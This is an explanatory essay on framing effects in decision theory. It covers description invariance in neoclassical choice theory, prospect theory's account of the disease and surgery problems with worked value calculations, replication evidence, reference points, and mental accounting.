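# How the description of options shapes choice, and what this means for theories of rational choice

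## How standard choice theory links objects to choices

In the study of decisions, a frame is the description under which a decision-maker considers an option, an outcome, an event or a whole problem. A framing effect is a change in choice or judgement caused by a change of description while the facts stay the same. The standard economic theory of choice does not allow for such an effect, because it relates options to choices and leaves out how the options are worded. From the late 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman collected cases in which the wording matters a good deal. Scholars still disagree about whether those cases reveal a fault in the people or a gap in the theory. The dispute now extends to language models, since they usually receive their options as text.

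Suppose a petrol station charges 48 dollars for a tank of petrol in cash and 50 dollars by card. The owner can put up a sign that gives the price as 50 dollars with a 2-dollar discount for cash, or as 48 dollars with a 2-dollar surcharge for cards. Drivers pay the same amounts under either sign, so an economist of the standard, or neoclassical, school predicts the same choices under both. This prediction follows from how neoclassical theory defines a choice.

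### Menus, preferences and utility

*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) begins with a set *X* of all the alternatives a person might face. A choice problem, or menu, is any nonempty subset *A* of *X*. A choice function *c* assigns to every menu *A* one of its members, *c*(*A*), the option the person chooses. At the petrol station, the menu has three members: paying 48 dollars in cash, paying 50 dollars by card, and driving on. The function also covers menus the person never faces. For instance, a job-seeker's choice function specifies the job she would take from every possible set of offers.

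Nothing so far makes the choices consistent with one another. For that, economists assume that the person has a preference relation, which they write *x* ≽ *y* and read as "*x* is at least as good as *y*". It has to satisfy two conditions:

- Completeness: for any two alternatives, *x* ≽ *y* or *y* ≽ *x*. If both hold, the person is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if *x* ≽ *y* and *y* ≽ *z*, then *x* ≽ *z*.

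Some philosophers deny that a rational person's preferences must be complete. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Someone who would pay a dollar to swap *a* for *c*, another to swap *c* for *b* and a third to swap *b* for *a* can end up with *a* again, three dollars poorer. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that this works only on a person who doesn't notice what is happening.

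A choice function is rationalizable if some preference relation ranks *c*(*A*) above everything else in *A*, for every menu *A*. With three alternatives, only six of the 24 possible choice functions are rationalizable. Rationalizability restricts only the form of a person's choices, so someone who always picks the most painful option available is rational in this sense.

A utility function *u* turns the ranking into numbers, so that *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) exactly when *x* ≽ *y*. This is always possible on a finite set, because we can assign 1 to the worst alternatives, 2 to the next worst, and so on. The person then behaves as if she were maximising *u* over the menu, whether or not she calculates anything.

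Risk needs one more step. A lottery *p* gives each prize *z* a probability *p*(*z*), and the probabilities add up to 1. The expected utility of the lottery is

*U*(*p*) = Σ *p*(*z*) *v*(*z*),

where *v*(*z*) is the value of the prize to the person and the sum runs over all the prizes. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that, with finitely many prizes, a preference relation over lotteries takes this form whenever it meets two further conditions. Continuity requires that if *a* is better than *b* and *b* is better than *c*, some gamble between *a* and *c* is exactly as good as *b*. Independence requires that if two lotteries differ in only one component, the person ranks them as she ranks that component.

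Suppose a person sets *v* at 0 for nothing, 0.85 for 3,000 dollars and 1 for 4,000 dollars. She prefers 3,000 dollars for certain (0.85) to an 80% chance of 4,000 (0.80). If both probabilities are divided by four, she still prefers the smaller prize, because a 25% chance of 3,000 dollars is worth 0.2125 and a 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.20. Of 7,932 students who answered both questions on Rubinstein's website, 44% reversed their preference, taking the sure 3,000 dollars in one problem and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the other. Economists call this pattern the Allais paradox, and many responded by weakening independence.

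### An assumption in the notation

Hardly anyone thought of weakening the assumption, illustrated by the petrol signs, that choice does not depend on how the options are described. A function returns one value for each input, and the only input to *c* is the menu. Both signs describe the same menu *A*. If a driver pays by card under the first sign and in cash under the second, an economist would have to write that *c*(*A*) is the card payment and also the cash payment, which is a contradiction. Because the notation cannot express a framing effect, the theory does not need an axiom to rule one out.

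The same thing happens with lotteries. In a two-stage game, a player might have a 25% chance of reaching the second stage and, once there, an 80% chance of winning 45 dollars. The overall chance of winning is 20%, so the theorist writes down the same *p* for this game as for a single draw with a 20% chance of 45 dollars. Any difference the two stages might have made to the player is therefore lost before the analysis starts.

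Description invariance is the requirement that equivalent descriptions of the same options lead to the same choice. In *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1981) used a term from logic for it, extensionality, meaning that the choice depends on the set of opportunities and not on how anyone describes that set. His example is a shopper with 100 dollars to spend on bread at 2 dollars and wine at 10. If her income and both prices double, she can afford exactly the same combinations of bread and wine, though every number has changed. Economists conclude without hesitation that she will buy what she bought before.

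Arrow wrote that it "is an axiom" that describing the options differently does not change the decision. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, argued that theorists assume this principle, called invariance, tacitly when they characterise the options, and do not state it as a testable axiom. They are right about the formal theory, because completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence all relate one alternative to another, and none refers to a description. But Arrow was right that economists rely on invariance as firmly as on any axiom. As a result, Thaler wrote in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, "framing cannot alter behavior" within economic theory.

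Tversky and Kahneman also ranked the assumptions behind expected utility by their appeal as rules for rational choice. They ranked cancellation, their name for the idea behind independence, lowest, followed by transitivity, dominance and, at the top, invariance. Dominance is the rule that a person should choose an option if it is better in some state of the world and at least as good in all others. Rival theories of the time dropped cancellation, and a few dropped transitivity, but they kept invariance.

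The two definitions differ on what counts as "the same options". Arrow asks whether the set of opportunities is the same, while Tversky and Kahneman ask whether the decision-maker, on reflection, would see two descriptions of one problem. An example from Luce and Raiffa, which Osborne and Rubinstein retell, shows why this matters. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salmon over steak. The waiter then remembers that snails and frog's legs are also available, and the diner, who detests both, switches to steak. No ranking of the four dishes fits both choices. But a kitchen that serves snails is probably a good one, so the diner has learned something about the steak. The inconsistency disappears if the theorist lists "good steak" and "poor steak" as separate alternatives.

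A theorist could reconcile any choice with the theory in this way, by counting "50 dollars with a discount forgone" and "50 dollars with a surcharge" as different objects. Description invariance would then rule out no choices. It restricts choice only once someone has decided which differences are in the options and not just in their descriptions, and the choice function doesn't help with that decision.

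### What a preference is

Economists also disagree about what the preference relation represents. On the revealed-preference view, which goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s, it summarises choices. Saying that a driver prefers cash to card means that she pays cash when she could use either, and the theory doesn't describe any mental process behind that choice. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) classify the strong form of this view as behaviourism. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real mental states that explain behaviour, much as electrons explain the tracks in a cloud chamber.

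Dietrich and List's main opponents are the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued in 2008 for a "mindless economics". Gul and Pesendorfer held that only choices should count as evidence in testing an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that this confuses a theory's evidence with its subject. Archaeologists, for example, use the pots and pans they dig up as evidence for theories about how people lived. Dietrich and List add that the evidence available to a science grows, and that economists have no good reason to exclude what people say or what psychologists measure.

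Rubinstein and Salant (2008) raise a more practical worry in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*. A manager who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order might pick candidate A without reading either file, because he likes whichever one is on top. An observer would wrongly infer that he prefers candidate A. Even if the manager's choices are perfectly regular, the observer misinterprets them by describing the options as candidates when the manager sees them as positions in a pile. Rubinstein and Salant conclude that economists who want to say anything about people's welfare must consider how people perceive the objects.

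A strict behaviourist, who refuses all talk of minds, can still record how options are described, because descriptions are observable. The sign at the petrol station is as visible as the price. Rubinstein and Salant make the same point about order. The classical analyst records the menu and the option taken, but when a web shop shows its goods in a list, anyone can observe the order too, and a person with a systematic method may choose differently from two lists of the same goods. An economist who leaves out the wording therefore needs a reason other than behaviourism.

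### Other kinds of consistency

Description invariance is easy to confuse with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns what else is on the menu. This condition requires that if a person chooses *x* from a menu, she also chooses *x* from any smaller menu drawn from it that still contains *x*. When *X* is finite, a choice function is rationalizable if and only if it meets this condition. The ranking that rationalizes her choices puts her choice from the whole of *X* first, her choice from the remaining objects second, and so on.

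Osborne and Rubinstein report an online experiment in which people broke this condition. Camera A had an average rating of 9.1 and 6 megapixels, and camera B had a rating of 8.3 and 9 megapixels. Participants split almost evenly, 48% to 52%. The experimenters then added camera C, which was worse than B on both counts. Only 2% chose it, but B's share rose to 68% and A's fell to 30%. If everyone had respected the condition, adding a camera could not have increased B's share. The theory can represent this failure because the menu itself changed, which gives the choice function two different inputs.

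Osborne and Rubinstein describe another experiment in which the description changed but the options did not. About 1,300 people compared holiday packages two at a time. Two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris, with the same hotel class, food rating and price of 574 dollars, listed in a different order. Nearly everyone said they were indifferent between the two. Yet a quarter of the participants ranked a third package, which had better food, a slightly poorer hotel and a price of 560 dollars, differently against one listing than against the other. Osborne and Rubinstein count this as a failure of transitivity, which requires treating the two listings as separate alternatives. If the listings are treated as a single alternative, the inconsistency is a framing effect.

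Procedure invariance requires that a preference stay the same however someone elicits it, for instance by asking a person to choose between two gambles or to put a price on each. Arrow recounts experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in which people often chose one gamble but gave it the lower price. Suppose that a woman chooses gamble P over gamble Q but values P at 3 dollars and Q at 4. Then P is better than Q, Q is as good as 4 dollars, 4 dollars is better than 3, and 3 dollars is as good as P. Arrow took this as a flat contradiction of transitivity, but it is one only if her prices and her choices express a single ranking, as procedure invariance asserts. The gambles and their wording can stay fixed throughout, so the result is not evidence about the effect of descriptions.

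### Discounts and surcharges

At the petrol station, only the sign differs, while the menu and the method of finding out what drivers want stay the same. Thaler (1980) drew attention to this case in *Toward a positive theory of consumer choice*, and Tversky and Kahneman explain it by the price that drivers treat as normal. Under the discount sign, the normal price looks like 50 dollars, and a driver who pays by card passes up a gain of 2 dollars. Under the surcharge sign, the normal price looks like 48 dollars, and the same driver takes a loss of 2 dollars. If losses weigh more than equal gains, as prospect theory holds, paying by card hurts more under the surcharge sign, and fewer drivers should do it.

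The standard account of the station links the object directly to the choice, while this one puts a description between them. The standard account leaves out a step, because someone has to turn both signs into "48 in cash, 50 by card" before deciding. Tversky and Kahneman call the result a canonical representation. In vision, people produce one effortlessly, so a white circle still looks round and white from a sharp angle in dim light. They argue that people do not do this spontaneously with choices. In the standard account, the theorist does it for them when writing down *A*.

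The petrol example is fairly thin evidence. Tversky and Kahneman mention that the credit card lobby "is said to" insist on the word discount. This is hearsay, and at best it is evidence of what lobbyists believe about customers. Data on payments do not settle the question either. *Payment Discounts and Surcharges*, a Boston Fed study of American payment diaries from 2015, found that some consumers switch to cash for a discount, mostly for small purchases such as petrol. But both accounts predict that consumers will respond to a price difference. A test has to hold the prices fixed and change only the label. The label has mattered enough to cause legal disputes. Several American states regulate card surcharges, and Zywicki, Manne and Stout, who are critical of the behavioural case against those laws, note that the courts have reached different results.

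In what economists call an extended choice function, the description is a separate input. The neoclassical prediction for the petrol station then becomes a special case, in which changing the sign does not change what drivers choose. This makes the prediction a claim about drivers that could be false.

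## Coding outcomes as gains or losses

A theory that treats the description of options as an input has to explain how it affects the choice. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) offered an explanation for choices between gambles, which they called prospects. They divided each choice into two phases, editing and evaluation, and expected utility theory covers only the second. During editing, a person forms a simpler mental representation of the options. During evaluation, she assigns a value to each edited option and chooses the one with the highest value.

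### How people edit prospects

Kahneman and Tversky listed six editing operations:

- Coding: the person counts each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what she has now. A win of 100 dollars enters as +100, whatever she has in the bank.
- Combination: she adds up the chances of identical outcomes. Two separate 25% chances of 200 dollars become a single 50% chance of 200.
- Segregation: she sets aside the part of a prospect that carries no risk. An 80% chance of 300 dollars with a 20% chance of 200 becomes a sure 200 plus an 80% chance of another 100.
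- Cancellation: she ignores whatever the prospects have in common. If two gambles both include a 20% chance of 200 dollars, she compares only the remainders.
- Simplification: she rounds the numbers and drops very unlikely outcomes. A 49% chance of 101 dollars becomes an even chance of 100.
- Detection of dominance: she looks for options that are worse than another in every respect, and rejects them without evaluating them any further.

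Cancellation can lead people to ignore a whole stage of a game. Kahneman and Tversky described a game with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where the player would get either a sure 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000. The player had to choose between these before the game began. Of 141 people, 78% chose the sure 3,000, as if they had already reached the second stage. When another group chose between the same overall chances without the stages, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

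The theory does not fix the order of the editing operations. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that the order can affect the edited prospects and probably varies with the options and the format of the display. For example, someone who rounds first may see that one gamble dominates another, while someone who goes straight to evaluation may miss it. This makes the editing phase realistic, but it also gives the theorist a lot of freedom to explain a choice after the fact.

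Coding is the operation that matters most for framing, and two problems in the 1979 paper isolate it. Kahneman and Tversky asked 70 people to imagine that they had just received 1,000 Israeli pounds and to choose between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000. The sure gain was chosen by 84%. Another 68 people imagined receiving 2,000 pounds and chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Only 31% took the sure loss. The sums were large, since the median family in Israel then lived on about 3,000 pounds a month.

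In both problems, the person can end up 1,500 pounds richer for certain, or take an even chance of ending up 1,000 or 2,000 pounds richer. Someone who cared only about final wealth would therefore make the same choice in both. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people ignored the bonus, because both options in each problem included it, and valued only the change that came afterwards.

The two bonus problems differ in more than their descriptions. In one, a person receives 1,000 pounds and may get more, while in the other she receives 2,000 and may have to give some back, which she could reasonably mind. The problems still show that final wealth is the wrong input to the value function.

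This part of the evidence has held up well. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and replicated the results for 94% of the items, though often with smaller effects. According to IPS News' *The Science Behind Human Irrationality Just Passed a Huge Test* (2020), all the original results held in Australia and Hong Kong, but only 77% did in Bulgaria and Chile. The psychologist Brian Nosek pointed out that the countries with the lowest replication rates also had the smallest samples.

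### How people value edited prospects

For a prospect that gives *x* with probability *p*, *y* with probability *q* and otherwise nothing, prospect theory sets the overall value at

*V* = π(*p*) *v*(*x*) + π(*q*) *v*(*y*).

A slightly different formula applies when all outcomes are gains or all are losses. The equation resembles expected utility, but *v* applies to gains and losses instead of final wealth, and a decision weight π(*p*) replaces each probability.

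The value function *v* is zero at the reference point and has three further properties. It is concave for gains, so the step from 10 to 20 dollars feels bigger than the step from 110 to 120. For losses it is convex, which means that each further dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property known as loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) later fitted a specific formula to the choices of 25 graduate students between monetary gambles:

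*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains, and *v*(*x*) = −2.25 (−*x*)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent produces the curvature and the factor 2.25 produces the loss aversion. With these values and unweighted probabilities, a person would refuse to stake 10 dollars on a coin toss unless she stood to win at least 25. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) reported a figure close to this in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, where most of a sample of undergraduates refused the bet if the prize was below 30 dollars.

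Decision weights differ from probabilities. Impossible events have a weight of 0 and certain events a weight of 1, but in between, people give too much weight to small chances and too little to moderate and large ones. As a result, the weights of an event and its opposite usually add up to less than 1. Raising a chance from 95% to 100% also has more effect than raising it from 30% to 35%.

The weights account for the Allais paradox, in which people choose a sure 3,000 dollars over an 80% chance of 4,000, but switch to the larger prize when both probabilities are divided by four, to 25% and 20%. Under the 1992 formula, the value of 3,000 dollars is about 0.78 times the value of 4,000. People therefore prefer the sure sum if the weight of an 80% chance is below 0.78, and they prefer the larger prize in the second choice if the weight of a 20% chance is more than 0.78 times the weight of a 25%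 chance. Both conditions can hold if the weights flatten out at low probabilities.

The Allais paradox requires only nonlinear weights, but a framing effect depends on both phases of choice, framing and evaluation. The wording must change how a person codes the outcomes, and the value function or the weights must be nonlinear. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) noted that if both were linear, the order of preference would not depend on the frame.

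### The disease problem in numbers

In the best-known demonstration, from that 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that was expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that one programme would save 200 people, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other 155 students read that 400 people would die under one programme, while the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

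If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, so the programmes are numerically the same in both versions, though critics dispute whether readers take the wordings as equivalent. Each wording implies a different reference point. Describing outcomes as people saved suggests a starting point at which the disease kills all 600, so every survivor is a gain. Describing them as deaths suggests a starting point at which nobody dies, so every death is a loss.

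Applying the 1992 formula to lives, and leaving the probabilities unweighted, gives these values:

| Wording | Value of the sure programme | Value of the gamble | Share choosing the sure programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 = 105.9 | ⅓ × 600^0.88 = 92.8 | 72% |
| Deaths | −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −438.5 | −2.25 × ⅔ × 600^0.88 = −417.7 | 22% |

The formula gives the sure programme a higher value than the gamble when outcomes are coded as lives saved, and a lower value when they are coded as deaths. It therefore reproduces the reversal, although its parameters come from choices about money and are only illustrative here.

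This reversal comes from the curvature of the value function, though people often mistakenly attribute it to loss aversion. Saving 200 people has more than a third of the value of saving 600, and losing 400 people is more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600. Any exponent below 1 gives the same reversal. In the deaths version, the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 multiplies both options, so it can't change which one is better. Without it, the values would be −194.9 for the certain option and −185.6 for the gamble, so the gamble would still have the higher value.

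With a power function, the size of the population also does not affect the comparison. Whether the disease threatens 600 people or 600,000, the sure programme is worth about 14% more than the gamble in the lives-saved version and is about 5% worse in the deaths version. For the same reason, the theory predicts the same reversal if the programmes refer to "a third of the population" instead of 200 people.

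The calculation predicts a stronger preference for the sure programme in the lives-saved version than for the gamble in the deaths version. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that the students' preferences showed the opposite, since 72% took the sure programme in the lives-saved version and 78% took the gamble in the deaths version. Decision weights can account for this. If a two-thirds chance has a weight of only 0.6, the value of the gamble in the deaths version rises from −417.7 to about −376, which makes it considerably more attractive than the certain deaths.

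Each student saw only one version, so the experiment doesn't show which students would have switched. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50% of the students, the gap between 72% and 22%, would have chosen the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that the inconsistency remains common even when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. People who saw their conflicting answers were typically puzzled. After rereading the problems, they still wanted the sure programme in the "lives saved" version and the gamble in the "lives lost" version, but they also wanted to be consistent.

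### Surgery or radiation

Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Amos Tversky (1982) studied the question in a medical setting in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*. They asked patients, physicians and business students to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation, using statistics about earlier patients. One version gave the number who lived. Out of 100 people who had surgery, 90 survived the operation, 68 were alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation, the figures were 100, 77 and 22. The other version gave the number who died. Ten of the surgical patients died during or soon after the operation, and none of the radiation patients died during treatment.

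Surgery offers a better chance than radiation of living for five years but carries an immediate risk. Tversky and Kahneman later reported that 18% of the participants chose radiation when they read the survival figures, and 44% when they read the mortality figures. The physicians and the statistically trained business students were no less susceptible than the patients. This result is harder to dismiss than the classroom result because physicians weigh such figures as part of their work, although the choice was still imaginary.

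The calculation for the disease problem doesn't apply to this study, because neither treatment has a certain outcome and no single exponent determines which is preferred. Tversky and Kahneman argued that avoiding the operation seems more important when it is described as cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% than when it is described as raising the chance of immediate survival from 90% to 100%. This is plausible, but it applies prospect theory more loosely than their explanation of the disease problem does. A simpler possibility is that the word "die" next to surgery puts people off.

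### How large and how robust the effect is

Later studies have confirmed the effect many times, though it is usually smaller than in 1981. Researchers often measure it by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means in standard deviations. *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions* (Anton Kühberger, 1998) combined 230 estimates from 136 studies with nearly 30,000 participants and found an average *d* of 0.31. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect* (Piñon and Gambara, 2005) covered studies from 1997 to 2003 and found 0.437 for risky choices.

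Averages like these combine close copies of the disease problem with quite different tasks. They also depend on which results were published, and journals tend to prefer positive findings. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reanalysed the earlier collection, corrected for this bias, and got a higher figure, 0.52, which suggests that selective publication did not create the effect.

Replications that report every result avoid the problem. Klein and colleagues repeated 13 psychological experiments with 6,344 participants in 36 samples for the Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014). Ten effects replicated consistently, including the disease problem's, with a *d* of 0.60, roughly half the original effect. Im and Chen (2022) found an effect of about the same size among more than 100,000 people in 49 countries who answered the problem in a survey on the Covid-19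 pandemic.

A 1999 meta-analysis by Kühberger and two colleagues, covering more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, found that 63% of people chose the sure option with gains and 41% with losses. The majority preference still reverses, but the gap of 22 points is less than half the 50 points in the original study. Most people could be giving the same answer under both wordings. A theory that predicts a switch for everyone is therefore wrong about many individuals, even if it is right about the average.

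Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, found hardly any effect when he put a version about Covid-19 to 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020. He expected a real pandemic to make people take the choice more seriously. The share choosing the sure option differed by about 5 percentage points between the two wordings, which was not statistically significant.

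Gaines changed the wording as well as the disease. His lives-saved version referred to saving "200 of those 600 people", which makes it easier to see that another 400 will die. He doubts that this explains the result, because his respondents differed most from the original students in the deaths version, where he had not added the phrase. If seriousness reduced the effect, people with closer experience of the pandemic should also have shown less of it. Instead, those who knew someone who had died of Covid-19 showed a gap of about 20 points, although the group was too small for the difference to be significant. Gaines also compared his result with 11 other estimates from 2020. Most were at least as large as the Many Labs effect, and none matched the original. His study looks like an outlier and gives little support to the idea that high stakes remove the effect.

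DeKay and colleagues (2022) varied many details at once to find out which ones matter. They used money, animals and crops as well as human lives, varied the number of lives at risk from 60 to 6,000, and stated the probabilities as fractions, percentages or words. The effect persisted under nearly all of these changes and averaged about 26 points, which fits the prediction that population size should not matter.

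*Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect*, a preregistered experiment with 807 participants, confirmed that the framing effect is smaller, though still sizeable, at extreme probabilities such as 1% and 99% than at moderate ones. A pooled analysis of 2,518 people showed the same pattern. We would expect something similar from the unweighted calculation. If the gamble has a 1% chance of saving all 600 people, and the sure programme saves 6, the difference in value between them falls from 13 to about 2.

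If people give a 1% chance as much extra decision weight as prospect theory suggests, most of them should prefer the gamble even in the lives-saved version. The 1999 meta-analysis tested for such a reversal at low probabilities and found none. The experiment with 807 participants compared five theories, and none accounted for all the results. Prospect theory came a close second to a model in which attention shifts between the better and worse outcomes of a gamble.

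The effect also depends on how completely the options are described. In the original problem, the description of the sure programme gives either the 200 people saved or the 400 who die, but not both, while the description of the gamble includes both of its possible outcomes. Several earlier studies found that the effect disappeared when the description of the sure option included both numbers. Prospect theory has no obvious explanation for this, because adding "and 400 will not be saved" doesn't change the outcome or its probability.

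*Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly from Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) tested 81 combinations of wordings. Whether a description mentioned good outcomes, bad outcomes or both explained a substantial part of people's choices, but a considerable framing effect remained. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete* (DeKay, 2026) reports a larger replication with 1,697 participants, closely matched to the American population. The effect appeared again among 477 participants who chose between fully described options. This contradicts the earlier belief that complete descriptions eliminate the effect, and counts against theories that people reduce the choice to categories, such as "some people live" against "perhaps nobody lives", because complete descriptions give them the same categories under both wordings. But those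 theories explain the effect of leaving out numbers better than prospect theory does, so neither approach explains all the results.

### What fixes the reference point

Whether people see an outcome as a gain or a loss depends on their reference point. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was usually the status quo but could be something else, especially what people expected. An unexpected tax deduction from a pay cheque feels like a loss, even though the worker is richer than she was the day before. A business owner who makes a small loss during a slump may count it as a gain if she had reason to expect a larger one.

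Tversky and Kahneman illustrated the consequences with a man at a racetrack who has lost 140 dollars and is considering a 10-dollar bet on a long shot in the last race, which would win back exactly what he has lost. Suppose the horse has one chance in 15 of winning, which makes the bet fair. If he measures outcomes from his present position, the bet offers a gain of 140 dollars or a loss of 10. The 1992 formula, with unweighted probabilities, gives it a value of about −11, and so predicts that he will keep his money. If he measures outcomes from his position that morning, going home means a loss of 140 dollars, with a value of about −174. The bet leads either to breaking even or to a loss of 150 dollars, with an overall value of about −173, so the formula predicts that he will bet. This fits Tversky and Kahneman's observation that long shots are most popular on the last race of the day.

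The theory could also explain either choice by the man, by assuming that he was thinking of the morning if he bets and of the present if he doesn't. In the disease problem, too, a theorist could place the reference point at 400 deaths, as if the sure programme were already in force. The gamble would then mix a gain of 400 lives with a loss of 200, and its value would be about −94, compared with zero for the sure programme. A theorist who can choose the reference point after seeing people's choices can explain either answer under either wording. To make a prediction, the theory needs a rule that fixes the reference point in advance.

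Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin (2006) proposed such a rule in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, the reference point is what the person recently expected to happen. Her utility has two parts, the ordinary value of what she gets and a further gain or loss from comparing it with what she expected:

*u*(*c* | *r*) = *m*(*c*) + μ(*m*(*c*) − *m*(*r*)),

where *c* is the outcome, *r* is the expected outcome, *m* is ordinary utility and μ counts losses more heavily than gains. If she was unsure what would happen, she compares the outcome with each possibility she had in mind, weighted by its probability. When several goods are involved, she makes the comparison separately for each.

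Kőszegi and Rabin also require expectations to be correct, meaning that a person can only expect to do what she would in fact do, given that expectation. Suppose a shopper values a pair of shoes at 100 dollars, finds them on sale for 90, and counts losses 2.25 times as much as gains. If she planned to buy the shoes, buying them gives her 100 − 90 = 10, while leaving without them gives her −225 + 90 = −135, so she buys. If she did not plan to buy anything, leaving gives her 0, while buying gives her 10 + 100 − 202.5 = −92.5, so she leaves. Both plans are consistent, and Kőszegi and Rabin call each one a personal equilibrium.

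With these numbers, the shopper has two consistent plans at any price between about 62 and 162 dollars. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that people choose whichever consistent plan is best for them. The shopper would then plan to buy the shoes, because that plan yields 10 and the plan not to buy yields 0. This gives a single prediction, but when there is no risk it is the same as the standard one, that the shopper buys whenever the shoes are worth more than their price.

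The evidence that people use their expectations as reference points is mixed. Abeler and colleagues (2011), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, paid students for counting zeros in tables of digits. Each student had an even chance of receiving her earnings or a fixed sum she knew in advance. Students with the larger fixed sum worked longer, and many students stopped exactly when their earnings matched the fixed sum, as Kőszegi and Rabin's model predicts. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, estimated which rule for setting the reference point best fitted people's choices between gambles, with stakes of up to a week's pay. They found little support for expectations; the most common reference points were the status quo and the highest amount a person could be sure of getting.

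An expectations rule also has trouble explaining choices in the disease problem. Both versions state that the disease is likely to kill 600 people. Anyone who took that forecast as the reference point would count each survivor as a gain under either wording, and would choose the sure programme both times. For the reversal to occur, people who read "will die" must instead compare outcomes with a state in which nobody dies. Tversky and Kahneman assumed that this happens, but the disease experiment recorded only choices, so the main evidence for the shift is the reversal itself.

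## Grouping outcomes, decisions and events

A person who has fixed a reference point still has to decide which gains and losses to count together. If she loses 10 dollars on the way to a play, she can treat the money as part of the cost of the evening or as a separate misfortune. She can judge a bet alone or along with her other bets, and she can think of a two-stage game as two draws or as one. These groupings matter under prospect theory's value function because the value of two outcomes taken together usually differs from the sum of their separate values. They would make no difference if people valued only the final result.

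### Lost tickets and cheap calculators

Tversky and Kahneman asked 200 students to imagine that they had paid 10 dollars for a theatre ticket and discovered on the way in that they had lost it. 46% said they would buy another. A separate group of 183 imagined that they had lost a 10-dollar note before buying a ticket, and 88% of them said they would still pay to see the play. In both cases the students had lost something worth 10 dollars, and seeing the play would cost them another 10.

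The explanation relies on mental accounts, which are groups of gains and costs that a person evaluates together and separately from the rest of her wealth. Someone who has lost her ticket adds the price of the replacement to the same account as the original, so the play now seems to cost 20 dollars. Someone who has lost a banknote doesn't count it in that account, so the play still seems to cost 10 dollars.

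Seeing both versions weakens the effect. Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1984 that people were more willing to replace a lost ticket if they had already answered the question about lost cash. Answering the lost-ticket question first did not change people's answers about the cash. Comparing the two cases apparently leads people to see the lost ticket as lost money, but not the reverse.

In the calculator problem, one group of students imagined buying a jacket for $125 and a calculator for $15. The salesman told them that another branch, 20 minutes' drive away, had the calculator for $10. A second group imagined buying a jacket for $15 and a calculator for $125, which the other branch had for $120. The drive would save $5 in either case, but 68% said they would make it for the cheap calculator and only 29% for the expensive one.

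The students could have compared the 5 dollars directly with the trouble of driving. Tversky and Kahneman call this the minimal account, because it includes only the direct consequences of the act. The students could also have considered the total bill, which falls from 140 dollars to 135 in both versions. Either way, the two groups should have given similar answers. The difference appears only if people judge the saving against the price of the calculator alone. In the formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992, a cut from 15 dollars to 10 then matters about a third more than a cut from 125 to 120. No version of the experiment displayed the total, so it is unknown whether the effect would persist if the total were shown, although the students saw both prices and could easily have added them.

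Shop prices fit the same pattern. Tversky and Kahneman cite work by John Pratt, David Wise and Richard Zeckhauser, who compared what different shops charged for the same product. When one product cost twice as much as another on average, the spread of its prices was 1.86 times as wide. This suggests that people shopping for a $150 item search little harder for a $15 saving than people shopping for a $50 item do for a $5 one. If they searched equally hard for every dollar they could save, the spread should have been about the same for cheap and expensive goods.

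### Why people group outcomes as they do

Thaler proposed in 1985 that people group outcomes in whatever way makes them feel best. The value function implies that they should keep gains apart, because the first dollars of each gain are the most enjoyable. They should combine losses, set a small loss against a larger gain, and keep a small gain apart from a large loss as a "silver lining". Under the 1992 formula for the value function, winning 50 dollars and 25 dollars separately has a value of 48.3, compared with 44.7 for winning 75 dollars at once. When Thaler asked students who would be happier, 64% chose the person who won twice.

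Thaler's silver-lining rule has weaker support. With the 1992 numbers, keeping a gain separate from a 200-dollar loss is better only if the gain is less than about 70 cents. Larger gains do more good when the person subtracts them from the loss. The rule could still hold for someone with a different value function, but it does not follow from loss aversion and curvature alone.

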